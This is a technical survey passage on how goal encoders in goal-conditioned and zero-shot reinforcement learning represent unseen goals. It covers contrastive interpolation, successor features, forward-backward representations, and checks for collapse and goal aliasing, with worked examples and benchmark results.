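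If an offline agent's encoder places an unseen goal next to a familiar state, the agent may travel to that state and stay there. An online agent can correct this mistake, because visiting the state makes its representation less similar to the goal's.

### Interpolation between goals

A request can fall between training goals or beyond them. If the training goals densely cover the range from 0 to 10, a request for 4.5 is inside the goal support even if 4.5 itself never occurred in training. If ψ changes by at most L per unit of distance, a goal at distance d from the nearest training goal has a latent goal within L × d of that neighbor's. In the tanh example, 4.5 maps to 0.716, which is between the 0.664 for goal 4 and the 0.762 for goal 5.

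Beyond the edge of the training data, d grows and the bound soon rules out almost no outputs. The same happens in a large gap inside the data. If the training goals form a wide ring, for example, a goal at the center has training goals on every side, but none of them is close.

Some planners also interpolate in latent space, averaging two latent goals to find a halfway point, but this isn't guaranteed to work. With the tanh encoder, the average of the latent goals for positions 0 and 10 is 0.482, which is the latent goal for position 2.6 rather than the midpoint, 5.

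Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, worked out when the average is meaningful. In their version, a learned matrix A predicts a future state's vector from the present one, so that the score can treat a climb differently from the descent. They replace the dot product with a score based on squared distance. They assume that the trained score equals the log density ratio, up to a constant, and that the vectors of all states together follow a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. The vector of a waypoint, a state on the way from s to g, then also follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean

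μ = Σ ( A ψ(s) + Aᵀ ψ(g) ), where Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c + 1)) AᵀA + ((c + 1)/c) I.

Here I is the identity matrix, and c limits the average squared size of the vectors' entries. If A = I and c is large, Σ is close to I/2 and the mean μ is the midpoint of ψ(s) and ψ(g). With c = 1, the mean is 0.8 times the midpoint. With c = 0.01, it is close to the origin for any endpoints. If A is a rotation and c is large, the mean is the average of a forward prediction from s and a backward prediction from g, which can differ from the midpoint.

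Even under these assumptions, μ is the average of the vectors that waypoints may have, and no state needs to have exactly that vector. In a constructed example, two goals are at (4, 5) and (6, 5), with a wall between them along x = 5. An encoder that copies the coordinates puts the midpoint at (5, 5), inside the wall. If the wall has a gap at its far end and many recordings pass through the gap, an encoder trained on time can place the two goals far apart with the gap about halfway between them, so the midpoint corresponds to a real intermediate state. If no recording passes through the gap, the midpoint can still be computed, but the data gives no reason to expect a usable state there. If the wall has a gap at each end, the average of the two routes may match neither route.

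Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional maze. A simple controller that steers straight for its target reached the hardest goals 18% of the time, and 84% of the time when it followed waypoints from latent interpolation. Waypoints from principal component analysis, a standard linear compression of the observations, worked less well. For tasks with 39 and 46 input dimensions, the researchers converted each predicted vector to the nearest recorded observation and measured that observation's distance from the true waypoint. This conversion always returns a real observation, so it can hide a predicted vector that matches no state. The researchers did not establish how errors in the method's assumptions affect the predictions.

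*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to unit-length vectors. The straight-line midpoint of two such vectors is shorter than 1, so the paper's planner, C-Slerp, moves along the surface of the sphere instead. A learned rotation accounts for the direction of time. The planner chooses the number of waypoints for each request and gives the policy the farthest one whose score passes a threshold. The method learned to stack five cubes with a gripper, a task at which the compared methods never succeeded. With a fixed number of waypoints, it made little progress on an eight-cube tower. These experiments test performance on long tasks rather than on goals withheld from training.

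C-Slerp's derivation assumes that the vectors of visited states spread evenly over the whole sphere. If this were exactly true, any unseen goal would have nearly the same vector as some visited state, so the policy would receive an input that resembles its training inputs. The threshold can't reliably detect this because it relies on the same learned scores.

### Tests on held-out goals

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for contrastive agents on OGBench, a standard benchmark. The agents succeeded 74%, 29%, 12% and 0% of the time when rearranging one, two, three and four cubes, and 16% of the time on a 24-button puzzle. Scoring sequences of three actions instead of single actions raised success from 1% to 42% on a 16-button puzzle with noisy data, but left the 24-button result almost unchanged, at 15%. These results don't separate the effect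 of longer tasks from that of new combinations, so they don't show how an agent handles an unseen goal in itself.

In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms to push a box, or to pick it up and place it, with goals in one quadrant of the workspace, then tested them on goals from all four. A standard contrastive agent and one with rotational symmetry built into its networks both did worse than agents trained on the whole workspace. The symmetric agent still clearly outperformed the standard one and varied less between runs.

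The symmetric networks treat a problem as unchanged when the scene and goal are rotated together by a multiple of 45 degrees. A 90-degree rotation maps the training quadrant onto the next one, so many of the new goals are rotated copies of old ones. The architecture gives the right answer for these new goals because pushing a box is nearly the same task in every direction, which would not be true if the table had a wall on one side.

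The test is easier than it looks. A quarter of the test goals fell in the training quadrant, so an agent that failed everywhere else could still have scored up to 25%. The researchers also restricted only the goals they commanded. Contrastive training takes its goals from visited states, so a box that slid into another quadrant would have supplied training goals there.

Goals that an agent rarely visits already cause difficulty. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViSA* that the encoders fit often-visited states too closely and misjudge the rest. Their method draws extra states from late in the same trajectory as additional information for training the encoders. On a real robot hand that turns a valve to a requested angle, its success rate reached about 60%, roughly 1.5 times that of the standard method. Broader sampling alone did not help. On a simulated valve task, raising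 γ to 0.999 or 0.9999 to select more distant goals made the results slightly worse and less consistent, and drawing the extra states from unrelated trajectories did worse than adding none.

These experiments don't measure how often contrastive agents succeed on feasible goals with zero training probability. None of them excludes a feasible region from both the commanded goals and the visited states and then tests the agent there. The experiment with the imaginary goal comes closest to p(g) = 0, but no agent could have reached that goal.

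## Specifying goals through successor features and forward-backward representations

Contrastive encoders estimate where the behavior recorded in the data tends to lead, whereas successor features and forward-backward representations estimate where each policy in a large family leads, including policies absent from the data. The agent selects a policy using a vector z, which it computes from the user's request at run time. The request can be a goal or any other reward that depends on the state, such as walking speed. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does not train again after it receives the request. With this approach, the agent may also fail to reach a goal because the features cannot express it or because z selects a policy that had little training.

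### Successor features

Let u(s) be a vector of d features of state s, which a designer may choose by hand or a network may learn. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted sum of the features that the agent will encounter:

U^π(s, a) = E[ u(s₁) + γ u(s₂) + γ² u(s₃) + … ],

where s₁ is the state after action a, and π chooses every later action. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = u(s) · w. The weights then move outside the sum, and the value of action a is

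Q(s, a) = U^π(s, a) · w.

A single set of successor features thus gives the value of π for every reward of this form. Finding a good policy for each reward takes one more step. Universal successor features use a network U(s, a, z) that covers a whole family of policies, in which each policy picks the best action for its own weights:

π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes U(s, a, z) · z.

During training, the algorithm draws a vector z, treats u(s) · z as the reward, and improves π_z for that reward. At run time, the user supplies a reward r, and linear regression finds the weights that fit it best over the states in the dataset:

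z = E[ u(s) u(s)ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ u(s) r(s) ].

For a goal g, the reward is 1 at g and 0 elsewhere. The agent then follows π_z.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) explain in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* when this works exactly. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the regression recovers the true weights w, and U(s, a, w) · w is the value of π_w for the requested reward. Because π_w picks the action with the highest value, it is greedy with respect to its own values, which makes it optimal. For any other reward, the regression finds the closest weighted sum of the features, which is the reward's projection onto their span, and the agent optimizes that instead.

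### A goal that the features cannot express

Suppose that a dataset contains three equally frequent states, and the user asks the agent to reach state C.

| State | Features | Requested reward | Fitted reward | Score with z = (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Summed over the three states, u uᵀ is the matrix with rows (1.81, 0.09) and (0.09, 1.01), and u r is (0.9, 0.1). Solving for z gives (0.9, 0.1) / 1.82. The last column omits the division by 1.82 because it doesn't change the ranking of the states.

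State A scores higher than C, so the agent prefers A. With γ = 0.99, the successor features of staying at A forever are (100, 0), worth 90, while those of staying at C are (90, 10), worth 82. Even an agent already at C would gain by leaving for A, if the trip took no more than ten steps and earned nothing on the way. It would travel to A competently and stay there. C is familiar, since it makes up a third of the data, and the successor features are exact, so the whole error comes from the projection.

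A third feature that is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere would solve the problem. The three feature vectors would then be linearly independent, so every reward on these states would lie in the span. An extra feature helps only if it is not a linear combination of the existing ones. For example, a third feature equal to the sum of the first two would not change the span or the agent's choice.

Changing the features can also solve this problem without adding dimensions. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length, as many implementations do, would give C a score of 1 and A a score of 0.994. The order is now correct, but a 1% error in the learned values could reverse it. Placing the three states at equal angles around a circle works much better. Whichever state is the goal, the fitted reward is 2/3 there and −1/3 at each of the other two states. This differs from the requested reward only by a constant,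 which does not change the best policy. Having the requested reward in the span of the features is therefore enough for an optimal policy, but not always necessary.

Touati and colleagues extend this idea to a ring of n positions on which the agent moves left or right. With only the sine and cosine of the position as features, the agent can reach any of the n goals optimally. On a grid with k dimensions, 2k such features suffice for all nᵏ goals.

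By contrast, the plain coordinates (x, y) do not work. A weighted sum of x and y keeps growing in one direction, so an agent asked for a spot near the middle of the room would continue to a wall. This happens even though the coordinates give every position a different vector, so an encoder can send the agent to the wrong place without any goal aliasing.

### The forward-backward factorization

Successor features need a separate method to supply u(s). Forward-backward representations, often shortened to FB, learn the features and the successor features together. They start from the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′. Let ρ(s′) be the share of the dataset that s′ makes up. FB trains two networks so that

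M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′), where π_z(s) is the action that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z.

Multiplying both sides by the reward r(s′) and summing over s′ gives the value of an action:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[ r(s′) B(s′) ].

The agent therefore sets z = E[ r(s) B(s) ]. For a goal g, only g contributes to this average, so z points in the direction of B(g), and the agent can use z = B(g) directly. The backward network B is then the goal encoder, and z is the latent goal.

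Dividing the successor measure by ρ gives, up to a constant factor, the ratio p(g | s, a) / p(g) from the discussion of contrastive encoders. A contrastive score fits the logarithm of this ratio for the behavior in the data. FB fits the ratio itself for every policy π_z, by linking each recorded step to the action that π_z would take next. FB can therefore give a high value to a goal that the agent can reach only by stitching, but it can also overrate actions missing from the data, which conservative training is meant to prevent.

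For a goal that never occurs in the data, this ratio is still undefined, and the two ways of computing z give different results. The reward for such a goal is 0 at every recorded state, so averaging over the dataset gives the zero vector. The network B always returns a vector for the goal, but that vector's direction depends on how the network extrapolates.

If the factorization were exact, π_z would be optimal for every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorization needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is infinitely many when states are continuous. With fewer dimensions, the value errors for some rewards can be arbitrarily large. Typical systems use 50 or 100 dimensions, so, like successor features, they guarantee optimal policies only for rewards in the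 span.

An agent can reach every goal without getting every value exactly right. For example, on a ring of 100 positions with two actions, an exact factorization needs at least 200 dimensions, but two well-chosen features are enough to reach any position.

The features that define the span can also differ from those the policy uses to perceive its surroundings. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains one encoder for states and another for tasks. For example, a robot in a building needs its joint angles for control, but the task may depend only on the layout of the rooms. Across 65 tasks, the method matched or beat earlier zero-shot methods, with the clearest gains when the agent saw only images.

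### From the first broad comparison to recent goal-reaching tests

Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods, testing FB and ten ways of learning the features that successor features need. The agents trained offline on existing exploration data from a maze and three simulated walking robots. Averaged over all tasks and datasets, FB reached 81% of the score of a standard offline algorithm that trained on each task's true reward. Features based on the Laplacian, which change slowly along recorded trajectories, came second with 74%.

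In the maze, the agents had to reach 20 positions spread over four rooms. On one dataset, FB scored 710 and the Laplacian features 707, while features trained to reconstruct the state scored 4. The state contained the agent's coordinates, so a network could reconstruct it without learning anything more useful than those coordinates. Contrastive features scored 736 on that dataset but only 12 and 19 on the other two. The researchers did not withhold any region of the maze from training, so these scores measure how well the features express goals, not how the agents handle unseen ones.

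FB was weaker at reaching goals in later tests. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods and ran them on tasks including several from OGBench. When a robot arm had to move a single cube, FB scored 2. HILP, which trains its features so that distances between them match travel times, scored 30. In a large maze, FB scored 25 and HILP scored 34.

Zheng and colleagues also found that FB may not converge. The policy depends on F, and F describes where the policy leads, so updating either one changes the target for the other. In an environment with three states and three actions, clear errors remained after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the behavior in the data and then improves the policy once. It reached its own, easier target almost exactly. On a simulated four-legged robot, it raised the score from 246 to 645, but on the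 OGBench domains it changed the score by at most 5 points in either direction. They suspect that one-step FB struggles on the OGBench tasks without images because a sparse goal reward reduces the whole task specification to one backward vector.

### Where the training vectors come from

A contrastive agent that feeds latent goals to its policy usually gets them by encoding states from its data. Successor-feature and FB agents also train on vectors that don't come from encoding a state. Touati and colleagues drew half of their training vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √d and computed the other half for random states in the data. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) still uses this equal mix. The support over z is therefore separate from the support over goals. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) makes it a condition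 for optimality that the inferred z lie within the distribution of training vectors.

Uniform sampling meets this condition in a weak sense, because it gives every direction some probability. Once rescaled, an unseen goal's vector always lies on the sphere, so a check on z alone would never flag it as out of support. But in 50 dimensions, only about one random direction in 10,000 lies within 60 degrees of any given z, so the policy may have had very little training near the z it receives.

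Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most uniform draws are also poor training tasks. The return of a policy for z is the dot product of z with the policy's total discounted features. If z is a random vector of length 1, the variance of the return across policies is, on average,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where the λ values measure how much achievable behavior varies along each direction of feature space. A robot's body limits what it can do, so most of these values are small when d is large. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same return, and training noise can hide the difference.

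The size of this effect depends partly on the sphere's radius, which is a convention. If the radius is √d, the division by d disappears, so the formula alone does not show that training will fail. The experiments are stronger evidence, because agents trained on uniform draws nearly stopped working on two of the three robots when Bendib and colleagues raised d from 50 to 1,000.

Their remedy takes training vectors from recorded behavior. They cut about 10,000 segments of random length from the dataset, add up the discounted features along each one, and rescale the sum to length 1. The result is the z that gives the segment its highest return. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these vectors and draw the training z from the mixture. One of their experiments compared several sources of z:

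| Source of z | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Segments | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to segments | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole trajectories performed poorly because each one blends several behaviors, and a four-legged robot that falls over spends much of the recording on the ground. The mixture raised scores by 20% on average across all the feature-learning methods tested, including FB. Adding uniform draws back generally made results worse.

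These tests covered walking, running and jumping, which resemble the recorded segments, but not reaching particular positions. The baseline used only uniform draws, not the equal mix of uniform draws and encoded states. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the policy little training on behavior that is feasible but rare in the data. Sampling from behavior could therefore make the policy worse at unusual goals.

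*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the sampling to choose vectors that help an online agent explore. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) draws z from the inside of the sphere as well as its surface. The length of z then controls how random the policy is, from uniformly random actions at the center to nearly deterministic ones at the surface.

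### Searching for a better vector at run time

Even when the family contains a good policy for a request, the inferred z may not select it. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, give two reasons. Projecting the reward onto the features can remove the part that matters, or all of it if the reward is orthogonal to every feature. The dataset may also contain few rewarded states, which makes the regression unreliable.

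The LoLA method tests how much better the agent could do if the trained policy network stayed frozen and only z changed. It searches over z using the task's true reward, starting from the inferred z and drawing several random variations. It runs each variation for 100 or 250 steps and scores it by the reward collected plus the pretrained network's estimate of the later return, then moves z toward the variations that scored best. After 20 episodes, performance had risen by about 10% on the simpler simulated robots and about 40% on a humanoid.

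A second method, ReLA, trains a small extra network to estimate the part of the reward that the projection lost. Its final gains were similar, but performance sometimes dropped at first. LoLA avoided the drop, partly because it can reset the simulator to any state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

Sikchi and colleagues also found that searching with the true reward consistently gave better results than searching with the projected one, which suggests that the projection is a major source of error. Offline search with the projected reward still improved on the policy for the inferred z, so that policy was not optimal even for the reward it had trained on.

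Search can only select a policy that the family contains. In the three-state example, the features of C are 0.9 times those of A plus 0.1 times those of B. C's score therefore always lies between the scores of A and B, and no z can make C the single best state. The walking tasks were also easier to search than a sparse goal would be, because they rewarded partial progress.

Search also makes it less clear what counts as "zero-shot". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats a search over policies the agent has already learned as a borderline case, because it creates no new behavior but takes longer as the number of policies grows. LoLA and ReLA are further from zero-shot because they collect new experience.

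*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each z on the rewards of recorded states. It weights each state's reward by how often π_z would visit that state compared with the dataset, which it estimates using F and B. Penalties keep z close to the inferred vector and discourage extreme weights. The method outperformed earlier ones on standard robot tasks. However, it gives no weight to states outside the data, so if no recorded state satisfies the goal, every z gets the same score.

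Some goal encoders can't represent the requested goal at all. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) works with a humanoid robot controller whose backward network, B, receives only the robot's own joint positions, velocities and body pose. A reward for opening a door or moving a cube depends on objects outside that input, so B assigns the same vector to an open door and a closed one whenever the robot's own state is the same. The method searches for latent commands without using F or B. It tries them in a simulator and evaluates their physical effect on the door or cube.

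## Checking whether the encoder keeps different goals apart

A goal encoder can encode an open door and a closed door almost identically, even when its input shows the door. A designer can look for this fault before running the agent, but the most common checks don't measure it.

### Collapse and aliasing

In complete collapse, the encoder gives every goal the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ but occupy far fewer dimensions than the latent space has, like points in a room that all lie close to one line. Goal aliasing occurs when the encoder gives two different goals the same, or nearly the same, vector. Complete collapse aliases every pair of goals, but dimensional collapse and aliasing can each occur without the other.

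Merging goals is sometimes correct. For example, two photographs of the same table in different light specify the same goal. Merging causes failures when the merged goals need different actions.

### Variance, effective rank and nearest neighbors

The simplest check is to encode a few thousand goals and compute the variance of each latent coordinate. If every variance is close to zero, the encoder has collapsed completely.

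Dimensional collapse shows up in the covariance matrix of the latent goals z₁, …, z_N, whose mean is z̄:

C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.

Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d measure how much the vectors spread along each of d perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, …, p_d, and the effective rank is

exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ).

Effective rank equals the number of dimensions, d, if the spread is the same in every direction, and 1 if all of it lies along a single line. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks effective rank during training, along with two alternatives. One is the number of largest values needed to make up 99% of the total. The other is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ denotes the same values.

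These measures can disagree. Suppose a four-dimensional latent space has eigenvalues 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The effective rank is 1.18 and the participation ratio is 1.06, but the 99% count is 3. Some studies compute the effective rank from the singular values of the centered vectors, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. This raises the effective rank to 2.23. A reported rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

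A low rank can be harmless. If every goal is a spot on the floor, two numbers identify it, so an encoder with 256 outputs can keep all the spots apart while using only two dimensions.

An encoder can map different goals to the same vector, which is called aliasing, even when its outputs have healthy variance and rank. For example, if goals are spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1, both outputs of the encoder ψ(x, y) = (|x|, y) vary, and the effective rank is 1.65 out of a possible 2. But the encoder gives the goals (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.2) the same vector, even though an agent between them has to move in opposite directions to reach them.

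Experiments in neighboring fields also show a loose link between rank and performance. *RankMe* (2022) found that among image encoders trained with the same method, those with higher rank usually classified better. On a dataset of car models, however, the encoder with the highest rank was not the most accurate, and the paper advises against using rank to compare different methods. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small language models and found that the effective rank of the output layer predicted performance imperfectly.

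*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studied value networks in single-task reinforcement learning. In 204 of 234 runs, the effective rank was highest before training began. On one simulated robot, the rank collapsed while the value estimates stayed stable. On another, the alarm for unstable values went off without a rank collapse.

A nearest-neighbor test checks directly for harmful aliasing. For a single state, it encodes a set of goals and finds the closest neighbors of each latent goal. It then compares the best first actions for neighboring goals, using actions from a planner, a simulator or demonstrations. Close neighbors that need different actions may be harmfully aliased.

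How far apart two latent goals must be depends on how sharply the policy responds to changes in the latent goal. Suppose the policy's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the latent goal. If two latent goals are ε apart and their correct actions are Δ apart, the policy's error is at least (Δ − Lε)/2 for one of them. With correct actions of −1 and +1, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the error is at least 0.95, so the policy barely moves or goes the wrong way for one of the goals. *Value as Memory* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for robot policies that receive nearly identical views of states that need different actions.

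The test should compare each pair of goals in several states. If two trays stand side by side, the best push may be the same for both when the cube is across the table and differ only when the cube is near them. The test should also include goals outside the training data. For example, an encoder that saturates can separate all the training goals but give different goals beyond their range the same representation.

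Plotting the latent space is a weaker check. *PF-RL* (2026) projects a robot agent's goal vectors onto two dimensions and shows that each task forms a compact cluster, well away from the others. This is good evidence that the encoder distinguishes between tasks, but it can't show whether the encoder separates different goals within a task, because aliasing those goals would also produce a compact cluster.

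### How contrastive training can lose dimensions

Contrastive training pushes the vectors of unrelated examples apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed that this prevents complete collapse, but that the vectors can still collapse along some dimensions. They trained SimCLR, a contrastive image encoder, on ImageNet and found that several singular values of the covariance of its 128-dimensional vectors were practically zero. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) still finds this problem in SimCLR, and its own variant nearly doubles the number of dominant dimensions on one image dataset.

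Jing and colleagues identify two causes. In image training, a positive pair consists of two distorted versions of the same photograph, and the encoder learns to ignore the distortion. For an encoder with a single linear layer W, they derive the rate of change of the weights during training:

dW/dt = W X, where X = (weighted covariance of the data) − (weighted covariance of the distortions).

X is negative along a direction where the distortions vary more than the data. If X stays fixed, the weights for that direction shrink exponentially toward zero.

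The other cause appears even with weak distortions, once the network has two or more layers. In a two-layer linear network, the strengths σ₁ and σ₂ with which the layers pass on a given direction obey

dσ₁/dt = σ₁ σ₂² x and dσ₂/dt = σ₂ σ₁² x,

where x is the positive value of X along that direction. Strong directions grow quickly and weak ones hardly grow. For example, let x = 1 for two directions, one with both strengths at 0.2 and the other with both at 0.1. By the time the first pair has reached 1, the second has reached only 0.115. The encoder's output along a direction depends on the product of the two strengths, so it is 1 for the first direction and 0.013 for the second. Negative examples do not remove this imbalance.

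In goal-conditioned training, the positive pair is a state and a later state from the same trajectory. A walking robot's leg angles cycle, so the present angle is a poor predictor of the angle at a random later moment, and encoding it does little to reduce the training loss. The robot's position in the maze changes more slowly. By analogy with the image result, an encoder might keep position and drop posture, which would matter only if a user asked for a particular posture. The proofs don't directly cover this case, because they assume one network for both members of the pair, while contrastive agents use two.

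Contrastive agents also place some states close together for good reason. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that after the agent first reaches a goal, the vectors for states along the successful path move toward the goal's vector, which leads the agent back to the goal. A check that flagged every close pair would wrongly flag these states too.

Even if the encoder separates two goals, the policy may respond weakly to the difference. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measures how much a policy's output changes when each input changes slightly, and what share of that sensitivity comes from the goal. The goal's share falls when training uses more distant relabeled goals or replaces goals from the same trajectory with random ones. Success on nearby goals also falls. Random goals widen the range of goals in training, but they weaken the link between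 the recorded action and the goal.

### Correct values with the direction missing

Many agents train the goal encoder as part of a value function and then feed its output to the policy. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that this output can be enough to compute values exactly but still be useless for choosing actions.

Their example is the line of integers. The agent moves one step left or right, and the reward is −1 until it arrives, so the best possible value depends only on the distance:

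V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ).

Suppose an encoder takes both the state s and the goal g and outputs |s − g|, which is enough to compute the value. From position 5, goals 4 and 6 both get the latent goal 1, so the policy receives the same input for both and can't choose the correct direction. If the encoder outputs s − g instead, the latent goals are 1 and −1, which are enough to determine both the value and the action.

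To state this in general, let S be the state, G the goal, A the optimal action, V the optimal value and Z the latent goal. The conditional mutual information I(A; G | S, Z) measures how much the full goal would still reveal about the optimal action to someone who already knows the state and the latent goal. The encoder is action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

and value-sufficient if

I(V; G | S, Z) = 0.

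On the integer line with equally many goals on each side of the state s, the distance |s − g| to the goal g is value-sufficient, but its action gap is one bit because it doesn't determine whether the agent should move left or right.

The action gap limits every policy that uses the encoder. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that the average error is

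(average divergence of the policy from P(A | S, Z)) + I(A; G | S, Z).

More data and better training can shrink the first term to zero. The second depends only on the encoder.

The first term is zero when the policy equals P(A | S, Z), which averages the optimal policies of all the goals that share a latent goal:

π(a | s, z) = E[ P*(a | s, G) | S = s, Z = z ].

On the integer line, the averaging policy moves left or right with equal probability, so it reaches a goal ten steps away in the minimum ten steps with probability 1 in 1,024. A policy that can output only one average movement would stand still, because the average of −1 and +1 is 0. If nine in ten training goals lay to the right, the averaging policy would usually walk right even when the user asked for a goal on the left. Aliasing can therefore look like confusion or like competent pursuit of another goal, depending on the mix of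 merged goals.

For a value-sufficient encoder, the action gap splits into two parts:

I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first part is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the value is known. It is usually positive because many goals are equally far away in different directions. The second part is how much of this uncertainty the latent goal removes. On the integer line, the first part is one bit. The output |s − g| removes none of it, while s − g removes all of it.

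### The Discrete Cube and the robot-arm tasks

Hyeon and colleagues tested this in an environment small enough to solve exactly. In their Discrete Cube, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid picks up a red or blue cube and places it on a requested cell. There are only 4,352 states and 32 goals, so an exhaustive search can find the optimal value and action for every state-goal pair. The researchers computed both gaps for 2,000 randomly constructed encoders and four designed ones.

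| What the latent goal keeps | Value gap | Action gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Only the direction of each displacement | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Only the distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only the optimal value | 0 | 0.23 |

The averaging policy ran on 600 tasks with each encoder and was allowed a few more steps than the shortest solution required. Success followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap. The encoder that kept only directions did well although it had lost most of the information about value. Among encoders with a small value gap, success rose with I(A; Z | S, V), as the decomposition predicts.

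The strength of this relationship depends on which encoders the researchers chose, as they note. But no network had to learn anything, so the failures come from the encoders alone. The averaging policy included all 32 goals, so the experiment shows what aliasing does to familiar goals.

A test closer to practice used a version of HIQL on the robot-arm tasks of the OGBench benchmark. In HIQL, a high-level policy proposes the latent vector of a subgoal several steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. HIQL normally trains its encoder with the value function, but the researchers trained the encoder together with the low-level policy to predict good recorded actions.

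| Task | Encoder trained on values | Encoder trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Three cubes | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Four cubes | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Four cubes, noisy data | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Household scene | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Cubes, from images | 0.05 | 0.53 |

When the researchers supplied correct subgoals from an optimal trajectory, the low-level policy with the value-trained encoder still did much worse, so poor planning does not explain the difference. The value estimates rose toward the goal along nearly the whole path, which rules out poor values as well.

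Separating goals does not account for all of the gains. A version without an encoder passed the complete subgoal to the low-level policy, so it merged no goals, yet it scored only 0.23 with three cubes, compared with 0.16 for the value-trained encoder and 0.41 for the action-trained one. A complete subgoal contains irrelevant detail that the high-level policy has to predict, and the action-trained encoder leaves much of it out. With two cubes, GCIQL, an agent with no hierarchy and no separate goal encoder, scored 0.69, higher than all of them.

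### Random goal codes in a maze

The maze experiments of Sakib and colleagues, which found little difference between a learned and an exact goal representation, seem to point the other way. Their learned version follows Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, who describe a goal by its distance in time from every state:

ψ(g) = ( s ↦ d*(s, g) ), where d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g).

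In a deterministic world, d* is the length of the shortest path. A practical system can store distances from a limited set of landmark states, or train a value function of the form u(s) · ψ(g) and use ψ(g) as the latent goal.

For the exact version, Sakib and colleagues divided the maze into cells and computed the path length from 256 landmarks to every cell. Then they damaged this table in steps. To measure the damage, they estimated each distance from the table by taking the shortest route through any landmark aᵢ,

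d̂(s, g) = minᵢ [ d(aᵢ, s) + ψᵢ(g) ],

and compared the ranking of these estimates with the true one. They avoided the more usual check, which trains a small network to predict distance from the latent goal. Such a network scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received raw coordinates, a random projection or the learned representation. Any vector that identifies the cell lets a flexible network look up the distance.

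On antmaze-large, where a four-legged robot walks through a large maze, nearby goals stayed in nearly perfect order under the strongest damage to long distances, but the most distant goals were ranked partly in reverse. Success fell by only 6.4 points, which was within the noise. In the extreme case, the researchers gave each cell a random vector with no information about distance.

| Goal code on antmaze-large | Success |
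|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% |
| Random code for each cell | 31.9% |

Attaching the same kind of random code to the agent's own position instead of the goal raised success by 39.6 points. Attaching exact distances to the state also more than doubled success, but helped somewhat less than random codes.

All these goal codes give different cells different vectors, even when the codes are random or when added noise makes the 256 distances wrong. The experiment varied the geometry of the latent space but left the identity of the goals almost intact, so it did not test what happens when an encoder merges cells. The code does merge all the goals inside a single cell, which evidently did little harm at this level of success.

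The test used five goals that the benchmark supplies separately from the training data. The training data did not include these exact states, but it very likely included other states in the same five cells, because it records a robot repeatedly walking to random locations. If so, training would have linked each cell's random code to useful actions.

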